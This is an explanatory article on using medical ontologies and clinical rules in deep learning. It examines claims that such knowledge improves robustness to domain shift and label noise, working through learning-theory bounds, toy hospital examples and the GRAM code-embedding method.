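# Medical ontologies and expert rules in deep learning: methods and evidence on robustness

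## Medical ontologies, clinical rules and the claim that they make networks robust

In medicine, knowledge-augmented deep learning means giving a neural network written medical knowledge in addition to training examples. The knowledge can be an ontology, which is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, or a clinical rule, which is an explicit if-then statement from a guideline or an expert. A system that combines a trained network with explicit symbols, rules or graphs is called a neuro-symbolic model. Researchers build such systems because labelled medical data are scarce and doctors want to see how a diagnosis was reached. Papers in the field often add the stronger claim that the knowledge makes the network robust, meaning that its accuracy holds up at a new hospital or when some of the training labels are wrong.

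### What the written knowledge looks like

SNOMED CT is the largest clinical ontology in wide use. It has more than 350,000 concepts for diseases, findings, body parts, organisms and procedures, and every concept has "is a" links to broader ones. A small fragment, simplified:

- Pneumonia (site: lung)
  - Infective pneumonia
    - Bacterial pneumonia (cause: bacterium)
    - Viral pneumonia (cause: virus)

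The entries in brackets also link the disease to concepts elsewhere in SNOMED CT. A concept can have several parents, so viral pneumonia also sits under viral infections of the lower airways.

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization, is used mainly for statistics on causes of death and hospital stays and, in many countries, for billing. In its tenth revision, each code has exactly one parent. Pneumonia from respiratory syncytial virus (J12.1) is under J12, "viral pneumonia, not elsewhere classified". Pneumonia from seasonal influenza is also viral, but it is under J10 with the other forms of influenza. Closeness in the ICD tree is therefore only a rough guide to medical similarity, which matters for any network that learns from the tree.

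The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, links well over a hundred vocabularies, including SNOMED CT and ICD. Terms with the same meaning share one identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both map to C0027051. UMLS also keeps the relations from its source vocabularies, even where those sources conflict. Researchers therefore often use it as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes joined by labelled links.

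An "is a" hierarchy does not tell anyone what viral pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Clinical rules come closer to that. Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, is a convenient example because ophthalmologists have an international scale that derives the grade from visible lesions:

| Grade | Name | Lesions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No visible abnormality |
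| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) only |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, or beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels within the retina in at least one; no sign of grade 4 |
| 4 | Proliferative | Newly grown vessels, or bleeding into the vitreous gel or just in front of the retina |

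Grade 3 can be written as the logical rule (H or B or A) and not N, where H, B and A are its three alternative findings and N is any sign of grade 4. A computer can evaluate this formula without error. Determining whether H is true is harder, because it requires finding and counting haemorrhages in a photograph, and a single photograph of the central retina does not show every quadrant in full. A rule-based grader therefore still depends on image recognition, usually by another trained network.

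*Medical-informed machine learning*, an overview of prior knowledge in medical decision systems, lists Markov models of disease progression, mathematical functions and probability distributions alongside ontologies and rules.

### Domain shift and label noise

Domain shift is a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is used on. If x is an image and y its true diagnosis, the pairs (x, y) follow different probability distributions in training and in the clinic. For retinopathy grading, *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) lists imaging devices, resolution settings and patient demographics as the usual causes. If a clinic switches to a lower-resolution camera, a microaneurysm that used to cover several dark pixels may now cover only one, and a network that learned to detect the larger spot misses it. A confounder, which is a feature such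 as the hospital or the patient's age that correlates with the label in training without determining the disease, worsens the problem. If most severe cases in the training set came from one hospital, the network can score well by recognising that hospital's camera.

Medical ontologies and clinical rules are among many methods proposed to make networks more robust. The review *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) sorts existing techniques by their place in the imaging pipeline, from acquisition standards and image processing through data augmentation and feature alignment to learning strategies. If a rule improves on a network that uses none of these techniques, that does not show it works better than colour augmentation, which takes a few lines of code.

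Label noise means errors in the training labels. Many large chest X-ray collections use a program to extract labels from radiologists' reports. If the program misses the negation in "no evidence of pneumonia", it wrongly labels the X-ray as showing pneumonia. This error is systematic because the same phrasing triggers it every time. Errors made by a tired grader who clicks the wrong button are closer to random.

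Random noise is surprisingly harmless in theory. Take a disease that is either present (y = 1) or absent, and let each label flip with probability ρ, whatever the image shows. The recorded label ỹ then follows

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · P(y = 1 | x).

With ρ = 0.2, an image with a 70% chance of disease gets the label "disease" 62% of the time. For every image, the more likely label remains the more likely one as long as ρ is below one half. With enough images, the best decision rule under the noisy labels is therefore the best rule under the clean ones. Real networks have finite data and can memorise wrong labels, so noise hurts them, but more data from the same hospital helps. It does not help a network that has learned to recognise the camera, which will fail elsewhere even if all its labels are correct.

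Domain shift and label noise also require different experiments. To measure the effect of domain shift, researchers train on one source, test on another, and report accuracy there (out-of-domain) alongside accuracy on data like the training data (in-domain). To measure the effect of label noise, they corrupt a known amount of the training labels and test on clean labels from the same source. A method can pass one test and fail the other. Counting haemorrhages may still work well on images from a new camera, but if the weight on each lesion is learned from training labels, wrong labels will produce wrong weights. Similarly, a program that uses an ontology to catch impossible diagnosis codes can clean up a training set without changing how much the network relies on the camera.

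A drop in measured accuracy between hospitals can come from differences in grading as well as from the network detecting signs of disease less reliably. If graders at the second hospital set the boundary between mild and moderate retinopathy differently, measured accuracy falls even when the network detects those signs as well as before. A method that narrows the drop may therefore only have brought the network's predictions closer to the second hospital's grading habits.

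### Where knowledge can enter a network

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It did not learn from data. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin developed knowledge-based artificial neural networks, which combined rules with learning. They converted each rule into a unit of the network, giving every condition the same initial positive weight ω and setting a threshold that could be reached only when all the conditions were met (2.5ω for a rule with three conditions). The network therefore followed the rules at first. Standard training on examples, including DNA sequences, then adjusted the weights, so the network could depart from the rules where they did not fit the data.

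Many variations have followed, and von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, give the most useful map of them. They define informed machine learning as learning from data plus prior knowledge, where the knowledge comes from an independent source, has a formal representation and enters the learning pipeline explicitly. Having a doctor label images does not count on its own. Their taxonomy sorts each method by three questions:

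- Where does the knowledge come from? The options are science, general knowledge of the world, and expert intuition.
- What form does it take? They distinguish eight, including logic rules, knowledge graphs, equations and simulation results.
- At what stage does it enter? It can enter the training data, the hypothesis set, the learning algorithm or the final hypothesis, which is the trained model.

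The hypothesis set, or hypothesis space, is the set of input-to-output functions that a learning method can choose from. Most of the surveyed papers build their knowledge into this set or into the learning algorithm.

Medicine is somewhat atypical in this survey. Scientific knowledge, which covers the natural sciences and engineering, accounts for more of the papers than either other source, and it mostly takes the form of equations or simulations. Expert knowledge mostly appears as probabilistic relations or human feedback. A retinopathy rule is expert knowledge in the form of logic, a less common combination, so success elsewhere in the survey is only weak evidence that such a rule will work.

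In medical deep learning, knowledge enters at six places, and the survey's stages fit most of them:

| Place | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code representations | The vector of numbers that stands for a diagnosis code borrows from the vectors of its parents in the ontology | Hypothesis set |
| Training penalty | The training loss rises when the outputs break a rule | Learning algorithm |
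| Intermediate concepts | The network first predicts named findings, such as haemorrhages, and computes the diagnosis from those alone | Hypothesis set |
| Parallel classifier | A rule-based classifier runs beside the network, and a further step combines the two answers | Final hypothesis |
| Labels | Rules or an ontology produce the training labels, or correct them | Training data |
| Retrieved text | A language model receives guideline passages or graph facts together with the question | None fits well, since training need not change |

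Other authors classify these methods differently. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, divide them into loss constraining, structural constraining and embedding, which roughly match the penalty, the built-in architecture and the code representations. They add that no taxonomy is generally accepted. Hassan, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, a survey for ophthalmology, distinguish hybrid systems, whose neural and symbolic modules do separate jobs, from unified systems, which build the symbols into the network.

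Where medical knowledge enters a model matters because the usual argument for robustness is about the hypothesis space, the set of functions the model can express, and the six places affect that space differently. A model that must compute the diagnosis from named findings cannot express every function that an ordinary network can. A training penalty raises the loss for some functions but leaves them available. Corrected labels leave the space unchanged and change the evidence used to choose a function from it.

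### The robustness claim and its references

In *XAI-MeD* (January 2026), Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta describe a system that combines clinical rules with neural networks. They state the robustness claim plainly in their related-work section, where they write that hybrid frameworks aim at robustness, among other things, "by embedding medical ontologies, rule-based systems, or expert graphs" in deep learning. They add that, in theory, "constraining the hypothesis space using domain priors improves out-of-distribution performance" because it steers the network towards medically meaningful features, and that in practice neuro-symbolic models "exhibit greater stability under domain shifts and label noise".

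The first of these describes an intention. The second is a theoretical result if someone has proved it, and the third is an empirical finding if someone has measured it. Each has two references, which are flawed.

For the empirical finding, Urooj and colleagues cite "Kazeminia 2020" and "Ma 2024". The title they give for Kazeminia belongs to the *SynthSeg* paper by Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), which has no author named Kazeminia. SynthSeg is a network that outlines brain structures in MRI scans. Billot and colleagues trained it on synthetic scans, generated from anatomical maps with random contrast and resolution, so that it would treat images from an unfamiliar scanner as one more variation. In von Rueden and colleagues' terms, its knowledge is a simulation that enters through the training data. The paper is serious work on domain shift, but it contains no ontology or clinical rules,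 does not deal with diagnosis, and does not test whether medical knowledge protects a network from wrong labels. A web search finds no paper with the title given for Ma 2024, "Knowledge Fusion for Robust Medical Image Classification", supposedly published in *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*.

The theoretical statement rests on "von Rueden 2021" and "Chen 2024". The first is the survey behind the taxonomy above. The reference list gives it the wrong title and places it in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, but von Rueden and colleagues published it in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*. The survey does treat the hypothesis set as a place for knowledge, but it classifies other people's methods, and the four main goals it found for them are data efficiency, accuracy, interpretability and conformity with known facts. Robustness to a new data source is not among them,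 although a reader could stretch "accuracy" to cover it. Chen 2024 is listed under *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but a search for its title did not find it. The dblp contents listing for *Nature Machine Intelligence, Volume 6* (2024) has no article of that name, though the listing skips some page ranges.

The remaining two references, "Sahoo 2022" and "Xu 2023", are cited for the statement of intent. Searches find neither title. The reference list places Sahoo at article number 102343 in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, but dblp's listing for volume 131 (2022) of that journal assigns the number to a paper by David Riaño and colleagues on adjusting the doses of one or two drugs.

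Only two of the six works are traceable. One is a survey, and the other shows robustness to new scanners without using ontologies or clinical rules. Neither tested whether such knowledge makes a diagnostic network more stable under domain shift or label noise. The other four works may still exist, since a search can miss a real paper, and a garbled reference can make one hard to find.

The claim could still be true, and others have said something similar about domain shift. In *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence*, a short overview of the field, Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) write that background knowledge can improve generalisation beyond the training sample. But they describe deep learning as robust to outliers and errors in the data and symbolic systems as brittle, and they give this contrast as a reason for combining the two. On that view, the network tolerates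 errors, while the rules contribute expert knowledge and an inspectable line of reasoning. Outliers and data errors are a broader category than wrong training labels, so this view does not flatly contradict Urooj and colleagues. Still, crediting the rules with resistance to label noise departs from the field's usual account of their strengths and needs experimental support. Urooj and colleagues test their system on images from other medical centres but report no experiment with corrupted labels.

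## Why ruling out hypotheses could help on new hospitals and noisy labels

Urooj and colleagues make the theoretical claim that constraining the hypothesis space improves accuracy on shifted data. Learning theorists have proved parts of this, though not specifically for medicine, and different parts rely on different assumptions. The proofs cover more patients from the same hospital, patients from a new hospital, and wrong training labels.

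### More patients from the same hospital

A learner searches its hypothesis space for a function that fits the training examples. In a large space, some function may fit by chance and then fail on new patients. Removing bad functions makes this less likely, but removing good ones reduces accuracy. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Generalization Bounds for Learning with Linear, Polygonal, Quadratic and Conic Side Knowledge*, analysed this effect for linear models. An expert makes statements about unlabelled cases, such as "this patient's risk is no higher than that one's", and each statement narrows the set of allowed coefficients. The smaller set gives a tighter bound on the gap between training error and error on new cases. Their guarantee holds only if the expert's statements are true.

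Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, analyse classifiers that output a probability for every label. A rule assigns to each image x a set of permitted labels. Their results use three quantities:

- The risk R(f) is the probability that model f gives to wrong labels, averaged over patients.
- The constraint violation V(f) is the probability that f gives to forbidden labels, averaged in the same way.
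- The rule's own error rate, written V_true here, is the share of patients whose true label the rule forbids.

One way to use the rule is to penalise violations during training. The learner then minimises R(f) + ρV(f), where ρ is now the weight of the penalty and no longer the flip probability of a noisy label. Write f_ρ for the resulting model, f_0 for the model with the lowest risk, and f_∞ for the model with the lowest violation. Wang and colleagues prove that

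R(f_0) ≤ R(f_ρ) ≤ R(f_0) + ρ(V(f_0) − V(f_∞)).

Because f_ρ minimises the penalised sum, R(f_ρ) + ρV(f_ρ) is at most R(f_0) + ρV(f_0). No model violates the rule less than f_∞, so the inequality still holds when V(f_∞) replaces V(f_ρ), and rearranging gives the result. With unlimited data from one hospital, the penalty is therefore at best harmless.

The penalty helps when data are limited. A similar argument gives V(f_ρ) ≤ V(f_∞) + 1/ρ, so the learner in effect searches only among models whose violation is within this bound. If some model can obey the rule completely, a penalty weight of 10 excludes every model that gives more than 10% of its probability to forbidden labels. Measuring violation requires no diagnoses, so hospitals can use their unlabelled images. With enough of these images, the error bound depends mainly on the complexity of the reduced set of models rather than that of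 the full hypothesis space.

With the same weight of 10, the penalty can also increase the risk by as much as 0.10 if f_0 assigns 1% of its probability to forbidden labels. Wang and colleagues show that some problems reach this upper bound, even when the rule is never wrong.

How much ruling out hypotheses helps depends on the rule. In the worked example, a linear classifier chooses among c labels, and the rule deletes one of them. With m training images, the bound on complexity falls from √(c/m) to no less than the average of √(c/m) and √((c − 1)/m), which is a reduction of at most about 5% for the five retinopathy grades. A rule that few models can satisfy would lower the bound more.

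The other way to use a rule is to leave training alone and correct the output. Before the scores become probabilities, the program subtracts a number μ from the score of every forbidden label. An infinite μ bans those labels outright. Wang and colleagues judge the correction by cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. They prove that some positive μ lowers this loss if and only if V(f) > V_true. In words, correction can help only a model that breaks the rule more than the true diagnoses do. The improvement is at least

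V(f)(1 − e^(−μ)) − μV_true.

Suppose a network gives 10% of its probability to forbidden labels and the rule is wrong for 2% of patients. With μ = 1, the loss falls by at least 0.043. With μ = 5, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall. With an outright ban, the loss becomes infinite because the true diagnoses of those 2% have zero probability.

Penalty and correction can interfere with each other, since a network that has learned to follow the rule leaves little to correct. Wang and colleagues show that if a network can completely follow this rule, which is wrong 2% of the time, then after training with a penalty weight of 50 or more, no correction lowers the loss further.

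All of these results assume that training patients and future patients come from one distribution, which a new hospital breaks.

### A bound for the new hospital

The standard result on shifted data comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h in the hypothesis space,

error at the new hospital ≤ error at the training hospital + D + λ.

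Any two classifiers in the space disagree at some rate at each hospital. The discrepancy, D, is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of errors at both hospitals that any single classifier in the space achieves.

Zhao (2026) sketches the proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error at the two hospitals. At the new hospital, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement there is at most their disagreement at the training hospital plus D. At the training hospital, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up the errors gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors at the two hospitals.

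Medical knowledge can change both of the extra terms by ruling out classifiers. Removing classifiers cannot raise D, which is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and cannot lower λ, which is a minimum over classifiers. A useful rule removes the classifiers that make D large and keeps one that makes λ small. This is the most defensible version of the claim that constraints improve robustness, but the claim can fail when a rule also removes the classifiers that keep λ small.

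Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, show how much D can fall. They keep only classifiers whose error at the training hospital is at most r, and they count only increases in disagreement from the training hospital to the new one. In a medical version of one of their examples, a blood value between 0 and 1 determines the disease, with the cut-off at 0.5, and every classifier is a threshold on that value. The training hospital tests only borderline patients, with values spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, while the new hospital tests everyone from 0 to 1.

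D is 0.90 over all thresholds, which makes the bound nearly useless, but it is zero among thresholds with a training error below 25%. Two thresholds that both do well on borderline patients lie close together, so they disagree even less often in the general population than among those patients.

The localised discrepancy also depends on which group the learner is trained on and which it is used on. For a learner trained on everyone and used on borderline patients, it is 0.18 at r = 0.01 and rises to 0.90 at r = 0.05. Ben-David and colleagues' D stays the same if the two groups are swapped.

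Zhang and colleagues need r to be larger than λ, because a stricter limit may rule out too many classifiers, including h* itself, and raise the best joint error. They also choose which classifiers to keep by accuracy at the training hospital, without considering whether they make medical sense. This matters a great deal when there is a confounder.

### Two hospitals and a scanner tag

Suppose half the patients at hospital A and half at hospital B have a disease. The presence or absence of a lesion in the image matches the true diagnosis for 90% of patients at both hospitals. Each image also carries a tag for the scanner. Hospital A sends its suspected cases to one machine, so the tag matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. Hospital B uses that machine for routine screening, so the tag matches only 5% of the time. Among patients with the same diagnosis, lesion and tag are independent. Zhao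 uses the same kind of toy model, with a core feature that stays reliable and a spurious one whose reliability changes between environments.

A learner trained at hospital A without constraints relies on the tag, which is 95% accurate at A and 5% accurate at B. A network that uses both features does no better. The tag and the lesion disagree for 14% of patients at A, and the tag is then right about twice as often as the lesion (9.5% of all patients against 4.5%), so the best combination still follows the tag.

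A model that must diagnose from the lesion is 90% accurate at both hospitals. Without that constraint, it is 95% accurate at A and 5% accurate at B, so the constraint would look harmful to anyone who tested only at A.

When the tag classifier and the lesion classifier are both available, they disagree on 14% of cases at A and 86% at B, so D is 0.72. The lesion classifier has the lowest joint error, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The three-term bound on the tag classifier's error at B is 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.97, close to its true error of 0.95. The lesion classifier's true error is 0.10, but its bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If a rule removes the tag classifier, D drops to zero and the lesion classifier's bound falls to 0.30.

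Selecting by accuracy at A does not achieve this. With r = 0.25, Zhang and colleagues' criterion keeps both classifiers. With r = 0.07, it deletes the lesion classifier and keeps the tag classifier, so D is also zero, but λ rises from 0.20 to 1. The information that the tag is unreliable has to come from outside hospital A, but it can be labelled images instead of a rule. If researchers pool equal numbers of labelled images from A and B, the tag classifier is right on half of them and the lesion classifier on 90%, so ordinary training picks the lesion classifier. Where such labels exist, a rule has to be judged against training on them.

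A penalty is less certain to rule out the tag classifier than an outright constraint. Suppose the rule is that the diagnosis must match the lesion. At hospital A, the tag classifier breaks this rule 14% of the time, so with a penalty weight of ρ its loss is 0.05 + 0.14ρ, against 0.10 for the lesion classifier. The lesion classifier therefore has the lower loss only if ρ exceeds about 0.36. Researchers usually tune such weights on held-out data from the training hospital, where weights below 0.36 give 95% accuracy and weights above it give 90%. Tuning would therefore choose a weight below 0.36, which selects the tag classifier again.

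Correcting the output has the same problem. A network that reads only the tag gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the tag's label. The correction multiplies the odds of the lesion's label by e^μ. The best value of this multiplier for patients at A is 9, because the lesion is right nine times out of ten. This is too small to overcome odds of 19 to 1, so no prediction changes and accuracy at B stays at 5%. Wang and colleagues' theorem on correction treats the model as fixed, so it also applies to the patients at B. It correctly implies that the loss there falls by at least 0.51, but this is because the network becomes less confident in its wrong answers, not because it corrects them.

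Retinal haemorrhages are not specific to diabetes, since high blood pressure and blocked retinal veins also cause them. The rule would fail at hospital B if B treated so many patients with those conditions that the lesion agreed with the diagnosis for only 40% of its patients.

| What holds at hospital B | Accuracy at B, free learner | Accuracy at B, lesion only |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 90% reliable, tag 5% | 5% | 90% |
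| Lesion 40% reliable, tag 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Lesion 40% reliable, tag 95% | 95% | 40% |

In the last row, B assigns its scanners as A does, and the constraint replaces an excellent classifier with one that does worse than chance. The constrained learner's accuracy at A is 90% in all three rows, and D is zero throughout because only one classifier is left, so neither reveals the failure. It shows up in λ, which has risen to 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. Researchers can estimate D from unlabelled images, but λ requires diagnoses from B. Zhao describes the same danger in methods that train a network to make images from different sources indistinguishable. These methods can lower the discrepancy while raising the best joint error.

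Sometimes, however, expert knowledge supplies information that no amount of data from hospital A could. Suppose A never treats children and hospital B does. Zhao argues that two versions of the world, with opposite diagnoses for the children, would produce identical training data at A. A model that learns only from that data will be wrong about the children in one of them. A rule about children can identify the right version, provided the rule is correct.

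### Only the features in use need to match

The discrepancy D can reach its maximum even when diagnosis is no harder. This can happen if the hypothesis space contains classifiers that read one irrelevant pixel, and that pixel is always red at A and yellow at B. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) call the condition based on D "overly strong" and replace it with one about features.

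Suppose each patient has n recorded features, and the true diagnosis depends on at most k of them. The learner may also use only functions of at most k features, but it need not know which features matter. Aaronson and colleagues prove that roughly (d + k log n)/ε training examples are enough, where d measures the complexity of the functions on any k features. With high probability, every permitted function that fits those examples perfectly has an error of at most ε. This holds at hospital A and at any other hospital where the features that matter have the same joint distribution, even if all the other features change arbitrarily.

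The features that matter are those that determine the true diagnosis and those that the learned function uses. For example, suppose feature 1 determines the diagnosis and feature 2 is 0 for every training patient. A function that copies feature 1 when feature 2 is 0 and reverses it when feature 2 is 1 fits the training data perfectly, but it is wrong about every patient at a hospital where feature 2 is always 1. Similarly, a network that also uses the scanner tag can fail at a new hospital even if an expert is right that lesions look the same everywhere.

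The relevant features need not have exactly the same distribution at A and B. Let q be the smallest ratio of an event's frequency at A to its frequency at B, over all events in the relevant features that are not too rare at B. For features that predict imperfectly, Aaronson and colleagues bound the error at B by (lowest training error + λ)/q + ε. In the two-hospital example, a learner with access to both features picks the tag. The lesion and tag disagree 14% of the time at A and 86% at B, so q is 0.16 and the bound exceeds 1. If the learner can use only the lesion, q is 1 and the bound is 0.30 + ε, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

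They also ran a test on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The training data came from California and the shifted data from Texas, with 711 columns of features. A statistical penalty controlled how many of them the model used. The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

| Features used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
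|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The extra 600 features left accuracy unchanged in California but lowered it by nearly ten points in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association and do not treat it as a check of their theorem, because they compared the features one at a time and do not know which ones determine income.

No expert chose the 102 features, so a clinical rule that limits a network to a few findings could make it more robust just because the rule is restrictive, regardless of its medical content.

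### Wrong labels

The mechanism is different for label noise, because a rule can directly counteract the recorded label. Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, study a network trained on both labels and knowledge. Training moves the output for each labelled image towards its recorded label, and the output for each image that the knowledge covers towards the value that the knowledge assigns. The average loss against the labels has weight 1 − w, and the average loss against the knowledge has weight w.

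Yang and Ren prove that gradient descent brings the outputs of a sufficiently wide network close to what they call the effective label. For each small cluster of nearly identical inputs, this is the value with the lowest combined loss over all the labels and knowledge values in the cluster. For a single image with label z, knowledge value g and squared loss, the network minimises (1 − w)(h − z)² + w(h − g)², and the minimum is at

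h = (1 − w)z + wg.

If a healthy patient is wrongly labelled 1 ("disease"), with a knowledge value of 0 and a knowledge weight of 0.7, the output converges to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts "healthy" because the knowledge outweighs the wrong label.

If a sick patient has the correct label 1 but the rule wrongly gives 0, the arithmetic is the same, so the output is again 0.3 and the network misses the disease. The training data contain no information that distinguishes these two patients.

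If every image has one label and one knowledge value, any weight above one half on the knowledge value makes the network predict the rule's answer whenever it conflicts with the label. When the labels are right for 80% of patients, this improves accuracy if the rule is right for 90%, but leaves the network less accurate than its training labels if the rule is right for only 70%.

This effect is weaker when a cluster contains several images. Random errors are usually a minority within a cluster, so the average label stays on the correct side of the cut-off even without a rule. If a labelling program mislabels every image in a cluster, only outside knowledge can correct the output. Such knowledge should therefore help most against systematic errors.

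The weight w is easy to misread because it applies to averages over two sets of images that may differ in size. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 images that the rule covers, of which 1,000 also have labels. With w = 0.7, each label has a weight of 0.3/1,000 and each knowledge value a weight of 0.7/10,000. On an image with both, the knowledge accounts for only 19% of the combined weight. The effective label of the healthy patient above becomes 0.81, which is closer to the wrong label than to the rule's value. The rule alone determines the output on the other 9,000 images, unless they closely resemble labelled ones. Yang and Ren therefore propose a second weight, which lets researchers set the knowledge's influence near labelled images separately from its influence elsewhere.

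They also work out when no weighting is good enough. Let Q_K be the error that remains after training on the knowledge alone, and Q_L the error that remains after training on the labels with the best amount of help from knowledge about similar images. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, their bound on the final error is

(1 − w)Q_L + wQ_K.

For a target error t, they ask that each of the two parts be at most t. This means w ≤ t/Q_K and 1 − w ≤ t/Q_L, and a weight that satisfies both exists only if

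t/Q_K + t/Q_L ≥ 1.

With Q_K = 0.3, Q_L = 0.2 and a target of 0.1, the sum is 0.83, and no choice of w guarantees the target, however many images the hospital collects. The target may still be reachable, because the result rests on an upper bound. Yang and Ren's corollary presents reaching the target as impossible, but their commentary says only that the guarantee is missing.

When the condition holds, the knowledge can greatly reduce the number of labels the network needs. If the knowledge alone meets the target, the network needs no labels. Otherwise, the number needed is multiplied by about (1 − t/Q_K)². With Q_K and Q_L both at 0.2 and the same target, the network would need a quarter as many labels.

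These figures show how the quantities depend on each other, but they can't be used to plan a study. The proof requires a network whose width grows as the inverse cluster size to the power 11b + 4, where b is the number of input dimensions. A network that wide would be impossible to build for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Yang and Ren say that much narrower networks work in practice. They also assume that the test patients come from the training distribution.

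Yang and Ren's main experiment uses a mathematical test function instead of medical data. The knowledge consists of an upper and a lower limit on the correct output. It reduced the error most when labels were few and noisy, and with well-chosen weights the error with noisy labels came close to the error with clean ones. But the limits were true for every input, because the "imperfect" knowledge was only looser, and the label noise was random. The experiment did not test false knowledge or systematic label errors, which are the cases a hospital should worry about.

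### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument for robustness at a new hospital has three premises: the knowledge is true there, it rules out the confounded solution, and the network can recognise the concepts it refers to. The example of patients with blocked retinal veins shows what happens when the first premise is false. The other two can fail even when every rule is correct.

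Many ontology rules are true everywhere but rule out no important hypotheses. Viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, so a network should never give "viral pneumonia" a higher probability than "pneumonia". A network that uses only the scanner tag can satisfy this rule perfectly by raising and lowering both probabilities together. In Wang and colleagues' terms, V(f_0) equals V(f_∞), so the penalty does no harm, but it also doesn't stop the network from relying on the tag. Ruling out such a network requires a rule that connects the diagnosis to something visible in the image.

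Researchers can check this premise using only data from hospital A. They train a classifier on the suspected confounder alone and count how often it breaks the rule. In the two-hospital example, the violation rate is 14% for the lesion rule and could be 0% for the pneumonia rule. The check works only for confounders that researchers already suspect.

The example took recognition for granted by giving the learner the lesion, but a real network has to find it in the pixels. If a lesion detector trained at A is right about the lesion for only 70% of patients at B, and its mistakes are independent of the diagnosis, the constrained learner's accuracy at B falls from 90% to 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), even though the rule is as accurate as before.

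The detector may also learn to detect the scanner tag instead of the lesion if it trains only on diagnoses, with no lesions marked. This is called a reasoning shortcut, because the network predicts the training labels correctly and always follows the rule "diagnose from the lesion", but its internal "lesion" concept represents the scanner tag. Its accuracy is 95% at A and 5% at B.

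## Ontology graphs as representations of medical codes

In health records, hospital staff enter each diagnosis, procedure and drug as a code. A model uses the code only to look up a vector of a few hundred numbers. The vectors usually start out random, and training adjusts them. A code that few patients have receives few adjustments, so its vector stays close to random. In MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, half of the codes appear fewer than a hundred times, according to *AutoMap* (2022). An ontology links each rare code to broader concepts that many more patients share.

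### How a rare code borrows from its ancestors

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, turned these links into part of the network. They give a basic vector e to every node of the hierarchy, codes and ancestors alike. The vector that the model uses for code i is then a weighted sum,

g_i = Σ_j α_ij e_j,

where j runs over the code itself and all its ancestors. The weights α_ij are positive and add up to 1. A small network scores each pair of code and ancestor,

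f(e_i, e_j) = uᵀ tanh(W[e_i; e_j] + b),

and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_ij = exp f(e_i, e_j) / Σ_k exp f(e_i, e_k).

The model represents a visit by adding up the vectors g of the visit's codes and applying tanh to the sum. A recurrent network then processes the visits in order, keeping a running summary, and makes the prediction. Training adjusts the basic vectors, the scoring network (u, W and b) and the recurrent network together to reduce the prediction error.

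Take a code with only five patients, and vectors of just two numbers. The code's own vector is still near its random start, at (−1.0, 0.5). Its parent, which thousands of patients have helped to train, is at (0.8, 0.2), and its grandparent is at (0.4, 0.4). If the scores are 0 for the code itself, 2 for the parent and 1 for the grandparent, the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The model therefore uses

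0.09 × (−1.0, 0.5) + 0.67 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.24 × (0.4, 0.4) = (0.54, 0.28),

which is much closer to the parent than to the random start.

In Choi and colleagues' model for predicting heart failure, the learned weights on a code's own vector and those of its ancestors varied with how common the code was and how many siblings it had. "Other pneumothorax" is rare and has only five siblings, so its parent's vector is also poorly trained, and most of the weight went to the highest ancestor. For a rare jaw-joint disorder with 139 siblings, more of the weight went to the parent. For unspecified essential hypertension, which is very common, most of the weight went to the code's own vector.

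However, GRAM does not rule out any set of code vectors. If u is zero, all the weights are equal, and a code with two ancestors p and q gets g = (e_i + e_p + e_q)/3. Training can produce any g by setting e_i = 3g − e_p − e_q. So GRAM can express every function the same network can express without an ontology, including one that relies on a hospital's peculiar habits, and the argument that knowledge shrinks the hypothesis space does not apply to GRAM. The hierarchy only changes which functions training is likely to find when examples are few.

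### Gains on rare diagnoses and small training sets

Choi and colleagues tested GRAM on 7,499 MIMIC-III patients. The model had to predict which of 283 groups of diagnoses would appear at the next visit. The scores below are the share of true diagnoses among its top 20 guesses, by how common the diagnosis was in the training data:

| Frequency of the diagnosis | Same network, no ontology | Every code replaced by its parent | GRAM |
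|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest fifth | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
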